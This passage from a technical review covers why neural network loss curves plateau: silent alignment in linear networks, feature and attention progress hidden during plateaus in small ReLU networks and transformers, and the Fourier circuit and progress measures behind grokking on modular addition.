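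The probe improves so much because the network has only one hidden unit. A linear layer with as many independent units as inputs preserves the whole input, so an unrestricted probe could recover β·x before training. In such a layer, alignment strengthens the useful direction relative to the others but adds no information.

### Linear networks with many directions

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, extended the two-weight calculation to whole networks without nonlinear functions. They split the task into modes, each of which connects a pattern in the input to a pattern in the output with some strength s. Each mode then follows its own version of the equation above:

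$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

The network learns stronger modes sooner. A mode of strength s takes roughly (1/s) ln(s/u₀) to learn. If u starts at 0.0001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at t = 1.3 and a mode of strength 1 at t = 4.6. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each one.

The exact solution assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also assumes that the initial weights are already aligned with the task's modes, so it describes how the modes grow but not how the weights align with them. In simulations, linear networks with small random initial weights followed the predicted curves fairly well, and so did a nonlinear tanh network. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

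Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, analysed the missing alignment stage and named it silent alignment. They tracked the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta}$$

where θ stands for all the weights. The kernel measures how much a small training step on example x′ changes the output for x. In silent alignment, it adapts to the task while it is still small and the loss is flat, and afterwards only its overall size grows.

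In a two-layer linear network with one output and whitened inputs, alignment takes about 1/s, and the loss starts to fall after about (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. A smaller σ therefore lengthens the plateau without delaying alignment. In networks with three or more layers, a smaller σ delays both alignment and the fall in loss by a similar factor, but alignment still came first in simulations.

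Atanasov and colleagues found the same order in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The kernel aligned by about t = 50, and the loss began to change at about t = 300.

Whitening matters because the first layer initially turns towards Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Suppose one input has variance 4, the other has variance 1, and the target depends equally on both. The early direction is then proportional to (4, 1), which is 31° away from the correct direction, (1, 1), so the weights have to turn again while the loss is falling. In experiments on photographs, less thorough whitening also meant that more of the kernel's change happened after the loss had started to fall.

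In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) proved that alignment also comes first when a very large network learns many modes from a random start. With an initial scale of ρ, the directions begin to match the task's modes after a time that doesn't depend on ρ. By time c ln(1/ρ), a network with enough hidden units has learned the modes with strengths above 1/(2c). The proof still requires whitened inputs, and the output layer has to start at exactly zero.

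In this limit, the many modes differ only slightly in strength, so their separate drops in loss merge into a smooth decline. Silent alignment can therefore happen without a sudden drop afterwards. Martin and colleagues study only how the network fits its training data, so their result doesn't cover performance on new examples.

### Why direction can change faster than size

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, give a more general account of two-layer networks. They combine the incoming and outgoing weights of each hidden neuron into one vector θ, with a length and a direction. Near zero,

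$$\text{speed of direction} \propto \lVert\theta\rVert^{k-2}, \qquad \text{speed of length} \propto \lVert\theta\rVert^{k-1}$$

where k is the number of small factors in the neuron's contribution to the output. It is 2 in both examples above. With k = 2, the direction turns at a speed that doesn't depend on the neuron's size, while the length grows exponentially. A neuron that starts smaller needs longer to become large, but no longer to turn. With k = 3, a smaller start slows both processes by the same factor, which fits the weaker separation in deeper linear networks.

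The paper turns this into a procedure that predicts a whole sequence of plateaus and drops:

1. Neurons that are too small to affect the output are "dormant". Each one turns towards the direction in which its output would correlate best with the network's remaining error.
2. The first dormant neuron to grow to length 1 becomes active.
3. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling.
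4. The error that remains becomes the new target for the dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats.

Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure matches gradient descent with very small steps in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights like a and b. The match becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero. For fully connected linear networks, they offered a conjecture that agrees with their simulations.

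The paper also applies the procedure to modular addition, using a network whose neurons square their inputs. In one experiment, the numbers were encoded with three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest. The theory covers only two-layer networks, and the paper acknowledges that many loss curves in practice have no visible steps.

The finished network may not use a direction that its neurons learned early. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two neurons with small initial weights that learn from a target with more than one direction. Both neurons first turn towards the bisector, which lies between the target's directions, while their lengths barely change. They then grow together until the network nears a saddle point.

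### When the search takes up the plateau

Silent alignment is fast because the gradient points clearly towards the target from the start. On tasks like sparse parity, where the useful part of the gradient is tiny, finding the right direction can take most of the training time.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty with leap complexity. When each input is +1 or −1, the target can be written as a sum of products of inputs. Leap complexity is the largest number of new inputs that any one product brings in when the products are added one at a time, in the order that makes this number as small as possible.

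| Target | Leap | Approximate steps with d inputs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ |

Single-pass training on a target with leap L is conjectured to take about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, apart from logarithmic factors and a few exceptional targets. With 100 inputs and constants ignored, learning the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ would take a million steps. Adding x₁x₂ to the target would reduce this to about a hundred, because the network could learn the first two inputs before the other two.

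In a simulation with 100 inputs and 300 neurons, the test error fell in steps. The network first learned a single input, then products of 5, 9 and 14 inputs. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and certain nested targets. Their proof applies to a procedure that trains the first layer on its own, limits the size of its weights, and then trains the second layer.

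The same proof shows that a plateau can contain very little usable progress. Suppose the target is a single product of D inputs, and first-layer training stops after a fraction of the planned steps that shrinks only as a power of ln d. By then, no weight has moved appreciably. If the network is also narrow, even the best possible new readout has an error of at least

$$1 - \frac{\ln d}{d^D}$$

where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The weights may already be drifting in a useful direction, as they do on sparse parity, but not by enough for a readout to use.

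### Better features before the loss falls

Alignment and usefulness therefore have to be measured separately. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Akash Kumar does both in a nonlinear network. The network has m hidden ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_j\,\mathrm{relu}(W_j\cdot x + B_j)$$

The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target depends on only r directions in the input space. The target is scaled so that always predicting zero gives a loss of 1. All the weights start small and train together. Multiplying every weight and bias by 0.01 makes the output 10,000 times smaller but leaves the shapes of the hidden features unchanged, so the features can improve while the output is still negligible.

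To find out which input directions the network responds to, Kumar uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}\bigr]$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, and the average is over all inputs. For f(x) = a w·x, this gives G = a²ww⊤, whose leading eigenvector points along w no matter how small a is. For a target with r directions, Kumar compares the subspace spanned by the r leading eigenvectors with the true one. The alignment score, A_min, is the squared cosine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. If the network has learned one of two directions perfectly but not the other at all, A_min is 0.

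The AGOP depends on the output weights too, so it can change even if the hidden features don't. Kumar therefore also refits the readout. Each hidden feature is first divided by the size of its weights and bias:

$$\varphi_j(x) = \frac{\mathrm{relu}(W_j\cdot x + B_j)}{\sqrt{\lVert W_j\rVert^2 + B_j^2}}$$

The refit error is the lowest error that any new readout v can reach within fixed limits:

$$R = \min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - \textstyle\sum_j v_j\varphi_j(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr], \qquad \lVert v\rVert_2 \le 32,\quad \lVert v\rVert_1 \le 64\sqrt r$$

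The same limits apply at every checkpoint, and they prevent the readout from using very large coefficients to extract faint traces of the target. The new readout is never installed in the network.

The main theorem covers targets that add up the same function of each direction. That function can be the cubic (t³ − 3t)/√6 or one of a family of damped versions of it. With suitable sizes and a small enough start, all of the following happen in the same run with high probability:

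- The loss stays close to 1 throughout a chosen window.
- At a checkpoint inside the window, A_min has risen by at least 1/2.
- At the same checkpoint, the refit error has fallen by more than 0.399.
- The network's own loss later drops below every value it had in the window.

The theorem shows that a network can gain both alignment and useful features during a plateau. However, it guarantees only a tiny drop in loss afterward. For one direction and the plain cubic, the paper's formula gives a drop of about 0.00000004. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the network goes on to solve the task.

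The required sizes are also impractical. For the same target and a failure probability of about 9%, the theorem requires more than 1,600 hidden units and about 4.7 million inputs. The initial weights must be smaller than e^(−10²⁶), which is far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so experiments are needed to test whether ordinary networks behave the same way. The theorem also assumes exact gradients averaged over all possible inputs, so it doesn't cover noise from training on finite batches.

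### What happened in small networks

Kumar's main experiments used 16 inputs, 32 hidden units and 21 targets, each with two relevant directions. Each target was trained from 50 random starts, again using averages over all inputs instead of samples. One target was proportional to SiLU(x₁)·x₂, where SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. By update 200, mean alignment had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and mean refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1. After 20,000 updates, the loss averaged 0.023.

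This target multiplies the two directions together, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the result suggests the effect is more general than the proof. But the size of the benefit varied a lot. The table compares the start of training with the end of each run's plateau, during which the loss stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 and varied by no more than 5%.

| Target | Rise in A_min | Fall in refit error | Loss after 20,000 updates |
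|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x₁)·x₂ | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.002 |
| Sum of cubics | 0.972 | 0.601 | 0.050 |
| SiLU(x₁)·x₂ | 0.972 | 0.307 | 0.023 |
| Sum of fourth-degree polynomials | 0.972 | 0.133 | 0.198 |
| Sum of absolute values | −0.013 to 0.727 | −0.021 | 0.147 |

For the fourth-degree target, alignment became almost perfect but the refit improved only modestly. To reproduce the target, the hidden units need suitable biases and combinations of the right directions, as well as the directions themselves. For the absolute values, the refit got slightly worse, and the alignment result is a range because some measurements were too close to distinguish numerically. The refit for SiLU(x₁)·x₂ got worse after update 200. Its error had fallen by 0.374 at that point, but by only 0.307 at the end of the plateau.

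A network can learn the right subspace without having a separate neuron for each direction. On SiLU(x₁)·x₂, many neurons continued to respond to mixtures of x₁ and x₂. A researcher looking for one neuron per feature could therefore miss this progress.

Four targets with a linear part, including sums of ReLU or sine functions, needed a separate experiment with 64 inputs because their plateaus were short. The median refit error fell by 0.31 to 0.61 during the plateau, but A_min rose by only 0.0004 to 0.22. The linear part of each target points along x₁ + x₂, so the networks had probably learned this combined direction before they separated the two inputs. Consistent with this, most of the small decrease in loss during these plateaus came from better predictions of the target's average and linear part.

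## Slowly learned attention in small transformers

Kumar's networks receive all their inputs at once, each in a fixed position. A transformer also has to learn which earlier positions matter for each output, and learning this can take up much of a plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this on the moving-window sum by changing the network's attention during training and measuring how long the loss stayed flat.

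### A short sequence by hand

The real task has 16 inputs, but four are enough to show the rule. Each input is a number from 1 to 16, and sums are modulo 17. If the inputs are 5, 14, 9 and 3, the network reads them, then a separator token, and must write 5, 2, 6, 12:

| Output | Inputs it depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | Copy |
| 2 | First and second | 5 + 14 = 19, less 17 |
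| 6 | Second and third | 14 + 9 = 23, less 17 |
| 12 | Third and fourth | 9 + 3 = 12 |

The network has one attention head, followed by an MLP and the readout. At position i, the head computes a score $A_{ij}$ for each position j up to i, and adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_V h_j, \qquad A_{ij}=(W_K h_j)\cdot(W_Q h_i)$$

The query and key weights, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what it passes on. To solve the task, the head has to bring the right two numbers together and the MLP has to add them.

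Most transformers apply a softmax to the attention scores, so that none of the scores are negative. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which omits the softmax, because earlier work had attributed sudden learning to the softmax's vanishing gradients. The loss still plateaued without it. A version with softmax had a longer plateau, and the same pattern appeared with more layers, more heads, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

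### What the network does on the plateau

The network soon learns to copy the first number. This partial solution removes only about a sixteenth of the loss on the outputs.

On each of the other 15 outputs, a head that has learned half of the right pattern barely lowers the loss. Without any information about the inputs, the lowest possible loss is about ln 17 ≈ 2.833. If the network uses one of the two inputs, it can rule out just one answer, because the other input is never 0, and the loss falls by only 2%, to ln 16 ≈ 2.773. This small drop may help to explain why the plateau was very brief when the task was to copy or reverse a sequence, since each output then depends on a single input. Gopalani and Hu suggest simply that reversing is easier.

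During the plateau, the network also tends to repeat the same number. Gopalani and Hu measure this with the repetition frequency ρ, the share of neighbouring pairs of outputs that are equal. The outputs 5, 2, 2, 2 score 2/3, because two of the three pairs match. In correct answers, the share is about 6%. Neighbouring outputs share an input, and after the first output, they match only if the inputs on either side of it are equal. In the network's outputs, the share rose to about 80% within the first 50 steps.

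Part of this may come from the network always outputting the highest-scoring token. If it assigns the same nearly even probabilities at every position, it outputs the same token every time. A high ρ therefore doesn't prove that the network strongly favors repetition. But repetition does seem easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when every output had to copy the first input.

The bias doesn't depend on repetition in the training data either. In a running-total task where neighbouring outputs can never be equal, the network rarely repeated a token immediately, but it still used only a few distinct tokens in each answer.

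### Hidden states that point the same way

The repeated outputs came with a change in the hidden states, the activation vectors at each position. Gopalani and Hu compared them using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over all pairs of output positions except the first, it rose to about 0.95 early in training. This is called representation collapse. It was absent at the start, so training must have produced it.

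The word "collapse" may suggest that the network has erased the differences between positions, but a high cosine can also come from adding the same vector everywhere. Suppose each hidden state is $h_i = m + r_i$, where m is common to all positions and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to m and to each other, with equal lengths. The cosine between any two states is then

$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

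which is 0.95 if m accounts for 95% of the squared length. The individual parts $r_i$ could be just as large as before, and a linear probe could ignore m.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The similarity approached 1 in the residual stream just after the attention layer but not just before it, and the vectors after the layer grew rapidly. The head may therefore have been adding nearly the same large vector at every position. This would still affect the output because the network rescales each hidden state before the readout, so a large shared part shrinks the rest.

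Researchers can subtract the average vector first, as Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) do for all their measures of representations in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. But the average cosine is then no longer useful. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) proves that for K centred vectors of equal length it is always −1/(K − 1), whatever the network has learned. The number of directions in which the centred vectors vary would be a better measure.

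### Attention improves before the loss

To track the useful change, Gopalani and Hu defined an attention progress measure. It is the share of the total attention, ignoring signs, that falls on the correct positions:

$$\mathrm{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

Here Ω is the set of input positions that each output depends on. If the scores for one output are 0.6 and −0.2 on the two correct positions, and the absolute scores elsewhere add up to 0.8, that output's share is (0.6 + 0.2)/1.6 = 0.5. Attention spread evenly over all visible positions would score below 0.1.

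The measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the whole run. It rose noticeably between about steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. Repetition and cosine similarity declined over the same period.

During the plateau, the hidden states therefore first become less diverse, then start to separate again as attention moves to the right positions. A researcher who saved checkpoints only at the start and just before the loss drops could miss the collapse.

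The progress measure has limits. It counts a negative score as progress, doesn't show whether the MLP can use the head's output, and requires knowing the correct positions in advance. The evidence that attention delays the drop in loss comes mainly from interventions.

### Changing the attention during training

In one set of experiments, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention scores at the correct positions by a constant c, for all outputs except the first, from a chosen training step onwards. In another, they froze parts of a fully trained network and trained the rest from random weights.

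| Change | Plateau | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | Peak of about 0.95 |
| Correct scores × 10 from the start | Shorter | Peak of about 0.6, very briefly |
| Correct scores × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the start | Much longer | High for much longer |
| Finished embeddings, query and key weights | None of note | Peak of about 0.45 |
| Finished embeddings and all attention weights | None of note | Peak of about 0.15 |
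| Finished MLP | Still long | Still collapsed |
| Finished embeddings and readout | Still long | Still collapsed |

Starting the tenfold scaling at step 25, 50 or 75 also worked. The similarity fell immediately, and the network then solved the task sooner.

The scaling results go in both directions, which makes them more convincing than a speed-up alone, but they don't fully explain the cause. Multiplying a score by 10 also multiplies the gradient that reaches it through the output, so the network could benefit from better attention, from learning attention faster, or both.

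In runs with the finished attention pattern frozen in place, the remaining layers learned quickly, so the plateau cannot be time spent learning to add modulo 17. The finished embeddings did not remove the plateau without the finished attention weights, so the embeddings don't explain the quick learning.

The failure of the finished MLP is harder to interpret. An MLP trained to add two numbers is of little use until the head outputs those numbers in the form the MLP was trained on, and the value and output weights in that run were still random. The query and key weights may therefore have been slow to learn on their own, or the untrained value and output weights may have held them back. A further test could train only the query and key weights, with everything else frozen in its finished state. If the plateau remained, the head would be slow to find the right positions even when everything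 it needs downstream already works.

### An earlier case: filling in a matrix

In the earlier work on matrix completion, Gopalani and colleagues found that attention contributed almost nothing during the plateau. They trained a four-layer transformer on 7 × 7 matrices with about 30% of the entries missing. Each matrix had rank at most 2, meaning every row was a combination of the same two rows, so the visible entries gave information about the missing ones. The loss, measured as squared error over all entries, dropped suddenly around step 15,000.

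Before the drop, the network copied the visible entries and wrote roughly 0 for the missing ones. Always writing 0 gives an average squared error of 2/9 ≈ 0.222 on the missing entries, given how the researchers generated the matrices. The measured error at step 4,000 was 0.224. When the researchers put the token for 0.44 in the gaps, the network copied that too.

They then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. At step 4,000, during the plateau, this left the error on missing entries unchanged at 0.224. In the finished network, it raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218, close to the plateau level.

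Putting the finished query, key and value weights into the step-4,000 network did not help either: the error on missing entries was still 0.225. The right attention weights are evidently not enough if the rest of the network can't yet use them. This is compatible with the moving-window sum results, where the other layers had time to train after receiving the finished attention.

Gopalani and colleagues also retrained one component at a time from random weights, with the others fixed at their trained values. The MLPs and the token embeddings, which encode the numerical values, learned without a plateau. The attention layers still had a plateau, but the loss dropped earlier than in normal training. The positional embeddings, which encode where each entry is, took the longest. Their loss dropped just before step 40,000, much later than when the whole network trained together. Trained components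 can therefore make another component learn more slowly, perhaps because they can no longer adapt to it.

The token embeddings did form a structure before the drop, arranged by sign and size in close to their final layout. The network needs this arrangement to copy visible numbers, so the arrangement had probably already lowered the loss early in training, which makes it weaker evidence of hidden progress than the attention measure on the moving-window sum. The positional embeddings grouped by column only after the drop.

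### Why the head may have to wait

Gopalani and Hu left open why attention is slow to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer an explanation for a simpler task. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, each with d numbers, and the target depends only on the last one:

$$y^*=W^*x_T$$

The model has one attention score $a_t$ for each position and a weight matrix W:

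$$y=W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(a)_t\,x_t$$

The model has to learn to attend only to the last vector (sparse attention) and to make W match W*. At first, its attention is spread evenly across all T vectors, so the last one gets only 1/T of it.

Let w be the component of W along W*, and Δa the amount by which the last position's score exceeds the others. Both start at zero. Near the start,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\approx\frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt d},\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}\approx\frac{w}{T\sqrt d}$$

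The attention gap has no gradient until w has moved, because selecting the right vector doesn't help if the model can't yet turn it into a better answer. But w can start learning immediately, since uniform attention lets a little of the relevant vector through. Each then speeds up the other, like the weights a and b in the earlier example of a product of small numbers.

Solving these equations gives

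$$w=\sinh\tau,\qquad \Delta a=\cosh\tau-1,\qquad \tau=\frac{t}{T\sqrt d}$$

At first, w grows in proportion to time, while the attention gap Δa grows roughly with the square of time. At τ = 0.1, w is about 0.100 but Δa is only 0.005.

The theory predicts that the plateau's length grows as T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Simulations of the simplified model matched this closely. A standard two-layer transformer, trained with Adam on a more realistic version of the task, also had longer plateaus for larger T and d. However, the exponents were about 0.80 for T and 1.29 for d, instead of the predicted 1 and 0.5.

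Repetition shortened the plateau. When the relevant vector appeared B times in a sequence, attention started B times closer to the solution, and the plateau in the simplified model was about B times shorter. Reusing the same relevant vector across many sequences also helped at first but slowed learning in the long run. In a harder task, where the network had to look up the value paired with a given token, repetition within sequences sped up learning by a factor of up to about 4, and repetition across sequences by up to about 2. Too much repetition led to solutions that failed on ordinary sequences.

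Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that the order of training steps can determine whether a one-head transformer learns to detect if an unknown symbol occurs anywhere in a string. If training starts from uniform attention, takes one step on the attention weights and then finds the best possible output weights, the model fails for at least one choice of symbol. With suitable step sizes, the model always succeeds if training takes one step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, and then trains the output weights further.

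In their experiments, this output-first procedure matched ordinary training on five of six tasks. The exception was detecting two symbols together, where it reached 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for ordinary training and 94% for training attention alone. That network had four heads, and the random output weights of some may already have favoured one of the symbols. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the delay before output weights become useful may help explain the plateau on the moving-window sum.

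Small initial weights can have a similar effect. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) analyses a one-layer softmax transformer whose weights all start at a small size ε. At first, its output depends mainly on the product of the value weights and the weights of two MLP layers, which is of order ε³. The query and key weights affect the output only through a correction with two more small factors, so they barely change while the other weights grow.

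These explanations rely on softmax, which starts with even attention and so lets some information through. Linear attention lets very little through at first, because tiny query and key weights make all the scores tiny. For a simplified form of linear attention, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives a plateau of about 1/(λ²ε), where λ measures the strength of the pattern and ε is the initial size of the weights. But in that analysis the query, key and value weights start equal and grow together, so attention does not lag. The theory closest to the original network therefore explains the plateau, but not why attention would learn more slowly than the other parts.

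Attention patterns are not always learned more slowly than values. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) reports the reverse, and *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) finds that the relative speeds depend on how the network parameterises its weights. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) studied a task with three groups of relevant positions. Their networks learned each attention pattern together with the weights that use it. Here too, parts of the network became more alike before they specialised, as all the heads first converged on the most informative group and individual heads moved to the others only later.

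### Using the right token before the loss halves

A rise in attention on the right token doesn't prove that the network uses that token. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) tested for use directly, which the probing experiments on addition did not do during the plateau. Each input string had K possible answers, and a separate selector determined which was right. Unlike the networks above, the four-layer transformer trained on a fixed set of examples. It soon learned each string's possible answers but ignored the selector, so its loss stayed near ln K for thousands of steps.

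At each evaluation, Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors among the examples and measured how much the loss rose. This increase passed 0.1 about halfway through the time the original loss took to fall below half of ln K, so the network was using the selector well before the main drop. Some of this lead comes from the thresholds, because with K = 20 the loss has to fall by about 1.5 to count as a drop, while an effect of 0.1 is enough to count as use. Most results also come from a single run per setting, and the waiting times varied a lot across repeated runs.

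### What carried over to language models

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same patterns in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of language models with public checkpoints. They had each model generate eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions and compared the hidden states in the last layer.

In four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters), the average cosine similarity between hidden states started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. Repeated tokens could make the hidden states similar just by giving the model the same input at each position, but the similarity was also high when the models sampled their tokens at random. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step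 600. These checkpoints show the recovery from high similarity but not the initial rise.

The near-parallel hidden states therefore appeared in both families, and Gopalani and Hu described the repeated answers for Pythia. They did not test whether the rest of the account applied to these models, and they reported no partial solution, attention progress measure or interventions on attention for them.

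Other work suggests that attention contributes little at this stage. Adler and colleagues replaced every head in early Pythia checkpoints with its average behaviour over a large body of text, and the loss did not change. This resembles the result for matrix completion, where making attention uniform had no effect before the loss dropped.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the hidden states vary in and also found an early collapse in both families. The measure subtracts the mean hidden state, so a vector added equally to every hidden state cannot explain the result. The models' outputs were repetitive during the collapse, and the number of directions later grew two- to threefold. The loss fell almost steadily throughout, so in language models the collapse does not indicate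 a loss plateau.

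## The circuit that grows during grokking on modular addition

Research on grokking provides the most detailed account of a mechanism that grows while performance looks flat. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, then went back through its training run to see when that method formed. Many later explanations of grokking build on this result.

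The network had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 hidden units. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign, and its target output was the sum of the two numbers modulo 113. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay and the full training set at every step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but held-out accuracy only approached 100% after about 10,000 steps.

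### Addition as rotation

Each number a from 0 to p − 1 corresponds to the point at angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets the angle between consecutive numbers. Adding b means turning by a further angle wb. Because p steps lead back to the start, the final angle depends only on the remainder of a + b after division by p.

The network does this in four steps:

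1. The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The network adds up these scores over a few frequencies.

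For example, take p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 3 + 6, which is 2 modulo 7. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and 0.623 and −0.782 for 6. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores are then:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

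A single frequency always gives the right answer the highest score, but with p = 113 the margin is tiny. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. Each extra frequency lowers the scores of some of the wrong answers that are still close to the right one.

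Step 2 is the hard part because it multiplies a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this, since it multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input. In this network, two of the four heads computed such products, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly made the embedded waves larger.

### How well the evidence supports the algorithm

Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. The weights from the MLP to the answer scores depended almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along these directions, waves in a + b explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activations.

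Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on these components:

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the answer scores | 0.00000007 |

Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 4.73. The ten directions are therefore enough to solve the task, and the network fails without them. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe or an erasure that only lowers accuracy. Not every correct network would show this result. A table of right answers contains all 56 frequencies in equal strength, so after removing five of them, the right answer would still score well above the others.

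Four more networks trained from different random starting weights gave the same result, though each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Networks trained with other moduli, more data or two layers also used versions of the algorithm. The algorithm fit the network less closely when Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

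### Restricted and excluded loss

The two main progress measures come from the same ablations. A Fourier transform writes the answer scores as a sum of waves in a and b. This splits them into a constant, the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and everything else:

$$z = z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{rest}}$$

**Restricted loss** is the loss computed with only $z_{\text{constant}} + z_{\text{key}}$ as the scores, so it is low if the Fourier circuit can solve the task by itself. **Excluded loss** is the training loss computed after removing $z_{\text{key}}$ from the scores. It is high if the network relies on the circuit even for its training examples, and low if it can still answer them from memory.

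A simplified example shows why the circuit can be hidden. Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a lead over every other answer. Memorisation does the same on training examples, but on held-out ones it gives its lead to a single wrong answer. With 113 possible answers, the losses are:

| Circuit's lead | Memorisation's lead | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
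| 0 | 15 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 4.73 | 15.0 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.000002 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.00001 | 4.73 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

In the middle row, the circuit could already answer held-out examples almost perfectly, but held-out accuracy would still be zero because the memorised answer scores higher.

Both measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that avoids this by removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. It gave broadly similar curves, but it still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves. Whether restricted loss gives early warning on other tasks is a separate question.

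### Three phases of training

The measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training and held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, held-out loss stays high | Falls | Stays high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Falls smoothly |
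| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Held-out loss drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling | Falls sharply |

During the 8,000 steps of circuit formation, the network came to depend on the Fourier circuit for examples it had already memorised. Neither the training loss nor the test loss showed this. Accuracy with only the key frequencies was also higher than the full network's accuracy during training, so leftover memorisation was making the network less accurate.

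Nanda and colleagues conclude that the sudden improvement happens during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. The order seems right, but the two stages are less distinct than their names suggest. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its rate of decline changed when the held-out loss began to drop. The circuit was therefore still getting stronger as the memorised answers faded, and both changes probably contributed to the sudden improvement.

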